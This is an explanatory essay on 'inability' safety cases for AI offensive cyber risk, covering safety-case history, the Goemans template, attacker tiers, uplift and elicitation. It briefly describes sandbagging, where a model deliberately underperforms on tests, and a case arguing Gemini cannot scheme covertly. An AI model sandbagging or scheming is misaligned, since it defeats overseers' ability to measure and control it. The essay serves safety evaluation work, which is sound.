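# Inability safety cases for offensive cyber risk

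## What an inability argument claims

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, even if someone removes all its safeguards. Developers use it to justify releasing a model. In cybersecurity, the concern is that the model could help people attack computer systems. The developer describes the attacks that would cause unacceptable harm, picks safe test tasks to stand in for them, asks experts what score would be worrying, runs the tests, and shows that the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. If the scores stay below the worrying level, the developer concludes that the model needs no special protection against misuse by hackers.

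The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, usually without writing it down. Writing it down shows how many assumptions are needed to conclude from a low score that a system is safe to release. Researchers have chosen to do this in the form of a safety case, a format that comes from older industries.

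### Where safety cases come from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice developed in Britain, mostly after disasters. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces its use in reactor design to the years after the Windscale nuclear accident of 1957, and legislation made it compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals without prescribing methods. The offshore oil industry came to safety cases later, when a public inquiry recommended them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Within a decade, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%, but the industry made other changes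 after the disaster, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Railways also developed safety cases in response to inquiries into their own failures, according to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*.

Aviation is a weaker precedent than the AI literature tends to suggest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls safety cases common in aviation, but *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) said that regulators had not yet widely mandated them, although some operators used them by choice. Makers of airliner software mostly follow the DO-178C guideline, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical code. Since 2011, they have also been able to justify departing from its methods with an explicit argument similar to a safety case.

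Early safety cases were narratives about a design. Engineers added an explicit argument because of software. Rushby recounts that in the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the safety case, so they began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. AI developers later had a similar problem, with plenty of test results but no written explanation of why those results should reassure anyone.

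A safety case can also do harm. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently concluded in a safety case that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper mitigation. He blames a culture of "paper safety", in which authors set out to show that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. This complaint persists. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation replaced its guidance on safety cases in June 2026, it gave as one aim a return to documents that operators actually use (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

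AI researchers took up the method in 2024. Policymakers had been asking developers to show that their systems were safe without saying what evidence would count. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites a proposed California law that called for a "positive safety determination" but was vague about the evidence for one. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as a tool both for companies regulating themselves and for governments. Google DeepMind proposed to use them for future systems, and Anthropic said that they had inspired a revision of its responsible scaling policy, its rules for matching precautions to a model's abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) then set out a template for one kind of argument, inability, applied to one risk, offensive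 cyber capability.

### Four reasons to call a system safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrate them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The AI system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might cause the harm if it ran free, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it.
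- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause the harm and reliably does not.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure. People accept the word of an AI adviser whose judgement they have reason to trust.

They expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems become more powerful. The inability argument comes first because it needs the least new research. Goemans and colleagues chose it for their template because it is the simplest and best understood of the four. It is also the first to fail as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rate its maximum strength as strong but its scalability as weak, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities the developer needs to rule out. Arguments about safeguards would then take its place,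 but even these usually depend on some claim about what the system cannot do.

### The standard argument in six steps

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six claims. In these claims, the "red team" is a group of experts who play the attacker.

1. The red team has identified strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause unacceptable outcomes if the system were unrestricted.
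2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for those strategies, such that a system unable to do the tasks is unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those very tasks (for example, on recordings of people doing them).
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
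6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

Only the third claim is a test result. The others are judgements about the people, tasks and methods behind the test, or about the future, and a developer who publishes only a score has not argued for any of them.

For the second claim, the developer needs to show that a model that can't do the proxy task also can't carry out the harmful strategy. Equivalently, any model capable of the attack must also be capable of the task. The proxy task therefore has to be no harder than the attack in any respect that matters, because otherwise a model could fail the task and still manage the attack. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, an AI system breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal another model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The proxy task is to identify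 weaknesses in login security from a list of relevant information, which meets the requirement because it is a small part of the break-in.

All six claims have to hold as if the developer had released the model openly and removed every restriction. Clymer and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the system running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. Refusals therefore don't support the argument, because a model that declines to write attack code may still be able to write it, and anyone who has the weights can try to train it to comply. The developer also can't rely on monitoring, account bans or terms of service.

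This is hard to reconcile with one of the ways Clymer and colleagues propose to support the argument over time. A model's abilities depend partly on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A better scaffold can make an old model more capable, and no red team is likely to find the best one. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could track progress in scaffolding and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, but they add that this works only while the weights are secure. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the developer of an open model needs their other suggestion, a margin of safety, meaning results so far below the dangerous level that foreseeable improvements would not close the gap.

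### Claims, arguments and evidence

The tests in a cyber safety case use terms from security work. A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of it. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security exercise that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, so success is easy to grade automatically. A cyber range is a larger exercise, a simulated network in which an agent (a model that acts through a scaffold) must chain many steps to reach a goal. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word, and testers often report the effort they allowed a model in tokens.

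Goemans and colleagues write their template in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world. Claims range from broad ones at the top to ones at the bottom that are specific enough to check directly against evidence. An argument connects one level to the next, and the template mostly uses two types. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when "no unacceptable cyber risk" is split into claims about particular attacks. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, as when a claim about real hacking is replaced with one about a test of hacking.

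Each step is sound only under some condition, which an author using CAE must state as a side-claim. Rushby gives the example of an aeroplane, which cannot be shown to be safe just by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because safety also depends on how the parts work together. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. The example below adds a defeater to a substitution that Goemans and colleagues describe.

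| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is poor at finding vulnerabilities. |
| Sub-claim | The model fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks. |
| Side-claim | The tasks and the test conditions represent real-world scenarios. |
| Evidence | The model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. |
| Defeater | The testers used a poor scaffold, and an attacker would get more out of the model. |

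If the defeater is true, the side-claim about test conditions fails, and the sub-claim no longer supports the claim about the model. The score is still accurate and the sub-claim still describes what happened, so readers can accept every number in a safety case and reject its conclusion.

Even a careful case of this kind does not prove its conclusion. Rushby calls such arguments inductive, meaning that their premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. He adds that there is no generally accepted method for measuring the strength of that support, so assessing it is a matter of judgement.

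### Failing, being unable, and being safe

Discussions of test results often run together three statements:

- The model did not do it in the test.
- The model cannot do it.
- The model adds no unacceptable risk.

An inability argument claims that a model would fail at a task in every attempt that a realistic attacker could arrange. A failed test covers only particular attempts with particular prompts, tools and computing budgets. The absence of a capability can never be observed directly, though a single success is enough to show that the capability exists. A capable model can also fail a test by chance alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in twenty, and its attempts are independent. It has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so a short test would probably miss the ability. An attacker who tried fifty times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

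Safety engineers have a more basic objection to reasoning from failed tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for presenting a system as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it just before release. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that not crashing in tests is only part of the argument. This criticism applies especially to inability arguments. An aircraft builder can point to the design feature that prevents a failure, but the developer of a weak model usually did not design the weakness and can only report measuring it. A developer who had deliberately limited what the model learned in training could also cite that decision.

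The step from "cannot" to "no unacceptable risk" depends on facts about the world outside the model. A model that cannot complete an attack alone may still help a person who does the rest, which is why Goemans and colleagues include experiments with human users among the possible tests. Conversely, a model may add little risk if attackers can already easily do what it does. Small risks can also add up, but in their example of decomposition, Goemans and colleagues simply assume that several risks, each acceptable on its own, remain acceptable together.

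Someone also has to decide what "unacceptable" means. Clymer and colleagues allow a numerical threshold, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use. Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold in words because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to such a probability. They leave the level of the threshold to an outside decision that weighs the model's benefits against its risks. A developer can therefore establish that the model is incapable of the listed attacks without showing that its release is acceptable.

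## The cyber template, from top claim to test score

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) published a template that arranges claims in a tree. The top claim is that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, and the bottom claims report single test results. They get from top to bottom by breaking claims into parts (decomposition) and replacing claims with stand-ins (substitution). Each decomposition needs a side-claim that the list of parts is complete, and each substitution needs one that the stand-in is fair. The AI system in the paper is hypothetical, so the tree contains no real scores.

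### From overall safety to cyber risk

The top claim contains no number. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a study of this template, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) discuss a numerical alternative, which is to claim that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a certain sum in damage is below a certain percentage. They note that a modest claim of this kind may deserve more confidence than a flat claim of safety. Goemans and colleagues chose words because nobody can yet check such a number reliably, and using one would suggest rigour that does not exist. They concede that words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Two developers with the same scores could fill in the same template and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

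A decomposition then splits overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The side-claim is that the list includes every major domain and that the risks are still acceptable when combined. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support the side-claim with third-party assessments, including by governments, or with standard hazard analysis. They treat this step as out of scope and follow only the cyber branch. In a real case, the developer would also have to say how it will release the model, because an open release needs a risk analysis that looks further ahead.

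Another decomposition divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use well-understood, currently observed techniques. Novel attacks are possible future ones that would use speculative AI capabilities for methods nobody knows yet. The side-claim is that the two categories cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues call this logically true because the categories are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used fits neither category, because it is neither "currently observed" nor unknown. A developer could fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, but would then have to address a larger class of novel attacks.

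Only the conventional branch is an inability argument. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer offers evidence that it monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the model offline quickly. These measures are all safeguards under the paper's definition, which covers technical or social mechanisms for preventing, mitigating or managing risks from the system. The case as a whole therefore depends on safeguards, although the claim about conventional attacks has to hold without them. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for the argument about novel attacks. Harm could come faster than the monitors can react, particularly when people are running copies of an open model, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a model down.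 They add that no language model released by 2024 had led to a novel attack.

Feakins and colleagues object that the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Attaching evidence directly to a claim is normal at the bottom of a tree, where claims are specific, but this claim is very broad. Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing argument, using made-up figures. In their version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and no novel attack in the past did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after it was detected. They say the result is not a strong argument. They think monitoring would quite likely miss some attacks, because attackers sometimes exploit flaws unnoticed for long periods. Past damage is also weak evidence here, because the claim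 concerns attacks that do not resemble past ones.

### Attackers, harms and targets

Conventional attacks are familiar enough to list, so the next decomposition splits them into risk models. Each risk model combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm (such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malware, or sending tailored deceptive emails) and a target, which ranges from hardened national infrastructure to "soft" targets outside it. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the easiest of the unacceptable scenarios, reasoning that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right scenarios. Work by recognised outside experts can support this claim, but governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may need help from national cybersecurity authorities.

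The paper ranks threat actors in seven tiers and gives most of them a budget for each operation.

| Tier | Description | Money and time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
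| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience, or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience, with a technical specialism | Up to $1,000, no time given |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition | None given |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Also includes companies that sell intrusion services | $1–10 million, several months |
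| Well-resourced nation state | Expertise in every part of the field, with state infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion, years |

The four lowest tiers have the same budget, so they differ mainly in skill. The moderately resourced state's budget is at least a thousand times the practitioner's, and the expert's falls somewhere in between. A developer who wanted to show that a model cannot turn practitioners into experts would first have to define "expert".

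Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising a threat actor's ability to that of a higher tier. By this definition, a criminal who uses a model to attack ten times as many victims, with no more skill than before, has received no uplift. They recognise this problem and ask for further research on attacks that become larger or more frequent. They also leave out AI systems that attack without a human behind them, which they considered speculative in 2024.

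The developer has to show that the system provides no uplift in any "realistic setting". The paper defines this as the prompts, enhancements and resources with which people may use the system under real-world constraints. The enhancements are those that are "practical and typical", such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, and the resources include computing budget and internet access. For a technical non-expert, this means roughly what can be done with $1,000 and a few weeks. The word "typical" makes the claim easier to defend, because an attacker with an unusually good scaffold arguably falls outside it. That attacker could still do damage, so a developer who relies on the word has to explain why such attackers are rare enough to ignore.

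### From a risk model to a test score

Goemans and colleagues work through one risk model in full. The claim is that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level or higher in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They define this infrastructure as the assets society needs to function, such as energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications, as well as private assets with similar cybersecurity standards.

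Developers cannot test this claim by letting people attack a real power station, so the template uses a substitution, replacing it with claims about scores on two suites of capture-the-flag tasks. The discovery tasks progress from finding a known flaw with the help of a short description, to finding flaws that existing tools can detect, to finding complex new flaws that those tools would miss. The exploitation tasks cover attacks on web applications and operating systems. Each suite has performance thresholds that correspond to the tiers of attacker. The substitution depends on a side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, meaning that a model scoring below the relevant threshold poses no concern in the real scenario.

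Goemans and colleagues write that this should follow if the model stays below the threshold "in either task suite". If "either" means "at least one", the condition is too weak. A model could be poor at finding new flaws but good at exploiting known ones, which are publicly described. The developer needs low scores on both suites, unless it can show that a weakness in one blocks the whole attack.

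The adequacy claim splits into two claims, one about the tasks and one about the thresholds. Good tasks resemble the steps of the real attack, or predict success at those steps in some other way. Good thresholds mark the scores at which a model would make a practical difference to an attacker, so the testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. Experiments with such people are the best evidence, and expert estimates can supplement them. The developer could also test how well people can use one set of evaluation results to forecast a model's performance under new conditions. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to be bad at, and suggest outside review of the choice.

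The developer then has to choose how to run the tests, and the paper describes three kinds. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works through a scaffold and a program grades it. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can add prompts or adjust the scaffold, and the testers can vary the amount of help to find the least that the model needs to succeed. In a human uplift study, a randomised controlled trial, people attempt the tasks with and without the model. The trial measures how much talking to the model helps people. It can miss the case where someone with technical skills builds an agent from the model that outperforms anything they could do by talking to it, so Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well. The claim about ability is therefore split into one claim for each kind of test. The side-claim, supported by expert input, is that together they cover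 the ways this attacker would use the model.

The last substitution replaces "the model cannot do the tasks" with "the model did not do them in this evaluation". Its side-claim is that the testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues divide the possible failures into two kinds. In "prosaic underelicitation", the testers use less effort or skill than the attacker could foreseeably manage. In sandbagging, the model deliberately performs badly, which Goemans and colleagues considered very unlikely for the models of 2024. The standard depends on the attacker, so a test for risk from non-experts may need only limited elicitation, while a test for risk from nation states needs the best known methods.

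The bottom claim is about what happened, and it is supported by the result and a second review of it. In the wording Barrett and colleagues quote, the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". They observe that such a claim can have a probability of 1 because it follows directly from the evidence. But the wording is too lenient for the claim it has to support. Under the risk model, the system must not raise a non-expert to apprentice level, yet a system that scored exactly as well as an apprentice would meet this wording while apparently giving a non-expert that level of skill. The bottom claim should be that the system scored below the baseline, preferably by a margin.

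### The example with invented scores

Suppose that a developer has 40 tasks in each suite and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Who attempted the tasks | Discovery tasks solved | Exploitation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 4 | 2 |
| Apprentices with internet search | 14 | 10 |
| The model, with human oversight | 8 | 4 |
| Non-experts with internet search and the model | 10 | 5 |

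The model scores below the apprentices on both suites, as do the non-experts who used it. Under the template's definition, this is not uplift, even though the model made non-experts two and a half times as successful at both kinds of task.

The developer needs a side-claim at every step from these scores to the top claim. The right-hand column gives an invented example of how each side-claim could be false.

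| Conclusion | Side-claim it needs | How the side-claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do no better on these tests. | The testers drew out all the ability that this attacker could. | A different scaffold raises the discovery score from 8 to 15. |
| The model cannot bring a non-expert to apprentice level on these tasks. | The kinds of test cover the ways a non-expert would use the model. | Participants had one afternoon, and an attacker has several weeks. |
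| It cannot do so against national infrastructure. | The tasks and thresholds reflect real attacks and real apprentices. | The tasks are harder than the work needed to attack a badly maintained system. |
| It gives no uplift in conventional attacks. | The developer tested the right risk models. | The model is much better at writing deceptive emails, which nobody tested. |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | Conventional and novel attacks cover everything, and the developer can deal with the novel ones. | The weights are public, so the developer cannot take the model offline. |
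| It poses no unacceptable risk overall. | The list of risk domains is complete, and the total is acceptable. | Several risks just below the line add up to one above it. |

If the scaffold in the first row exists, the model beats the apprentices at discovery and the argument fails at its lowest step. Failures at higher steps would not change the scores. In the fourth row, for instance, the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities, but the developer wrongly concludes that it gives no help with conventional attacks either.

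The third row is hard to check from a total score. Suppose the eight discovery tasks the model solved are all the known flaws in the suite, and it failed every task involving a new one. Its score is 20%, but it found every known flaw it was tested on, which may be enough against an operator who is slow to install updates. A reader would notice this only if the developer published results by type of task. Goemans and colleagues similarly warn that combined scores may not represent everything a model can do in the real world.

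The human results are also uncertain because people in a study may not have an attacker's motives or work under an attacker's constraints. If the apprentices made little effort, their baseline is too low and the model faces a stricter test than the developer intended. If the non-experts using the model made little effort, the study understates how much the model would help a determined criminal. Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data from human uplift studies makes an inability case less credible.

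### What the template leaves unsupported

Goemans and colleagues explicitly leave three side-claims as assumptions without evidence:

- Conventional and novel attacks together include every attack that could make the cyber risk unacceptable.
- The choice of tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that need checking.
- Ordinary underelicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test would understate the model's ability.

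Each of these is a claim that a list is complete. The first is nearly a matter of definition, so a developer could settle it by improving the definitions. The other two are claims about the world, and the usual way to test them is to ask people with no stake in the release to look for missing items. In their conclusion, Goemans and colleagues ask whether developers have identified all relevant risk models and how many kinds of evaluation are enough. They call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

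The paper also leaves some defeaters unanswered. It does not say how a developer would cope with an attack that outpaces its monitoring, how to guarantee that executives would withdraw a profitable model, or what to do when fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability the model has, for example because the training demonstrations suit the model badly. It says a full safety case should set out mitigations for all of these. For attackers who have better training data than the testers, or who keep their improvements secret, it suggests setting the thresholds conservatively, which works only if someone can estimate how much those advantages help.

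They call the template a proof of concept, say they are significantly uncertain about its specifics, and write that it "does not guarantee safety", because some of its claims could be false, which would invalidate the conclusion. The AI Security Institute adds that a full case for a current system would need arguments about the organisation as well as the model, for example that the developer has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

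### Whether anyone has used it

When the AI Security Institute announced the template, it asked organisations to apply templates like it to real systems. In early 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that frontier AI companies had not yet published any safety cases. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a full cyber inability case that follows the template.

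OpenAI came close in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at capture-the-flag tasks, to imitate what a malicious user with the weights might do. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High", the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger of the two models did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release.

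This study has several parts of the template: an attacker who modifies the model, proxy tasks, a threshold and a serious attempt at elicitation. OpenAI did not present it as a safety case with side-claims and defeaters. Part of its reasoning also relies on a comparison with another model, which Goemans and colleagues do not use. If gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is not dangerous, then gpt-oss is not dangerous. This argument works only if OpenAI was right about o3 and the model that does worse on the tests is also less useful in real attacks.

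In 2025, Google DeepMind published a real inability case for a risk other than cyber. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. According to the case, a scheming model would need both a very high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and Gemini's results on proxy tasks show it lacks at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers praised the case's clarity but found missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters. They could not tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

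The reviewers' most serious objection would hold even if every test result were correct. They looked for cases of severe harm caused without stealth and found, among others, the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If an ordinary mistake by someone with privileged access can do that much damage, a model that fails a stealth test may still be able to cause severe harm. A cyber case could fail in the same way if it rested on a wrong assumption about which abilities an attack requires.

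Most of what developers publish on cyber risk is less explicit than this. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, has a published framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The firms set capability thresholds and judge from evidence whether a model has reached them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute criticizes these frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

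Companies that build products on these models would also find the full argument useful. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Such a company has to make a safety case for its own product and could build on the AI developer's case for the model, but the researchers found that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available to customers. For their trial, they used Google DeepMind's scheming case because it was already public.

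## Choosing attack scenarios: is the easiest one enough?

Developers cannot test a model on every attack someone might attempt with it. Goemans and colleagues therefore choose the easiest harmful scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, and assume that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in others. Their safety case relies on this assumption to draw a conclusion about all untested conventional attacks from the model's failure on a few tests.

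### One ladder or several

The premise holds if any model able to help with a hard attack could also help with the easiest one. People fit this pattern fairly well. Someone who can find a new flaw in an operating system can nearly always exploit an old one, because they learned the basics first. Language models do not learn in the same order, and their abilities are less even.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ranks its cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) warns that this is an inexact guide, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and it easily completes others that people find hard.

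An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates how uneven a model's abilities can be. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks, graded by the skill an attacker would need. It solved both of the trivial tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The success rate fell as the tasks got harder, but the model still solved a hard task despite failing half of the easy ones.

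The differences between skills were larger. The model succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. These figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks in total, and the model is now old. But the risk model that Goemans and colleagues work through in full concerns finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and exploitation was this model's weakest skill. A developer who followed their example and stopped there would have seen only the most reassuring results.

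An uneven model can also help an attacker more than its average score suggests, because a person can do the parts the model is bad at. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the non-profit SaferAI, treats an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a hard attack has three steps, and a non-expert succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 2% of the time. The whole attack then works 0.9% of the time. A model that is useless at the first two steps but raises the third to 40% makes the whole attack work 18% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

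Now suppose an easier attack consists of just the first two steps. The non-expert succeeds 45% of the time, with or without the model. A developer who tested only this attack would find that the model makes no difference to it, and would wrongly conclude that the non-expert could not carry out harder attacks with the model's help.

It is also unclear how a developer should decide which attack is easiest. In Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the usual measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team took. Murray and colleagues note that some tasks take long because they are tedious rather than hard. They found no reliable measure for BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities, so they combined four rankings from a language model and asked an expert to check a sample. They add that different AI models may not pass the tasks in the same order, in which case no single ranking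 would be right for all of them.

Goemans and colleagues refer to the easiest risk models in the plural, so a developer could choose the easiest harmful scenario for each kind of skill, such as deception, writing malware or evading detection. A consistent order of difficulty is more plausible within one skill than across all of them. The premise that a model which fails the easiest scenario will also fail harder ones is fairly safe for a model that fails nearly everything. It matters most for models in the middle, which fail some easy scenarios and are good at parts of harder ones.

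### Old techniques at a new scale

Testing the easiest scenarios covers only conventional attacks, and Goemans and colleagues leave novel ones to monitoring. An attack that uses familiar techniques on a previously impractical scale doesn't fit well into either category.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why such attacks have been rare. Attackers usually either put a lot of work into one valuable target or run the same cheap attack on millions of people. Tailoring an attack to each of a million victims would take too much human labour. They use a simple model of an attack's value to a criminal:

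value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have had little reason to bother with it. A language model that reduces the cost could make thousands of obscure programs worth attacking. It could also raise the profit per victim by picking out what is valuable in each victim's files.

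Carlini and colleagues tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Conventional software for detecting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found over 600, and over 95% of its finds were real. The conventional software cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, so in 2025 the better method was often not worth the money. The researchers expected that to change as prices fell.

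Both branches of the template could miss an attack of this kind. Each technique is well understood, so the attack counts as conventional, and the developer asks whether the model raises a person to a higher tier. Carlini and colleagues assume a criminal group that already has the necessary skills, so the answer may well be no. Monitors on the novel branch look for unknown methods and would find only known ones. The developer could count a large increase in scale as novel, but would then have to say how large the increase must be.

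*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds based on rare, spectacular events, such as the complete compromise of a fully updated and well-defended network, can lead developers to neglect gradual changes in common attacks.

Goemans and colleagues propose broad monitoring, in which the developer would get help from specialist firms and government agencies, join industry groups that share threat information, and regularly review new research. These measures could reveal a rise in ordinary attacks, but only if the developer counts attacks as well as looking for new types.

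If the developer finds a problem, its last resort is to withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are public. Even withdrawing a closed model may not delay attackers for long, because an open-weight model may soon match its capabilities. In July 2026 AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

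### What a jump between tiers leaves out

The template counts uplift only when an attacker reaches the level of a higher tier. Murray and colleagues instead distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (attacks on larger or better-defended victims). Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift from throughput uplift, an increase in the speed and scale of attacks. They judged in 2025 that current AI mainly increased speed and scale, so a developer using the template's definition would have missed the main effect they found.

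A model can make an attack worthwhile just by lowering its cost. Suppose that an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and earns the criminal $2,000 when it does, so each attempt is worth $2 on average. If an attempt takes $20 of human labour, no rational criminal will make it. If a model no more skilled than the person it replaces can do the same work for 50 cents, the attack becomes profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the general point that low success rates remain economically viable when attackers can make attempts on a massive scale. For the same reason, a model's unreliability protects victims less than one might expect. Carlini and colleagues observe that if 10% of a model's exploits fail because it hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

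A model can also make attackers faster or more skilled without moving them up a tier. The practitioner tier covers people with 3 to 10 years of experience, so a model could bring someone from the bottom of that range to the top without providing uplift under the template's definition. Someone who finishes an exploit in two days instead of two weeks also stays in the same tier, although the target has much less time to install a fix.

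*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows why extra attack attempts need their own estimate. It models the additional harm from AI with the capability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, across five tiers of attacker. In the three lower tiers, AI adds attempts and makes them more likely to succeed. In the top two, AI leads less skilled newcomers to attempt elite intrusions, and most fail. Their success rate is below that of the established attackers, but the paper still allows for some added harm because there are more attempts.

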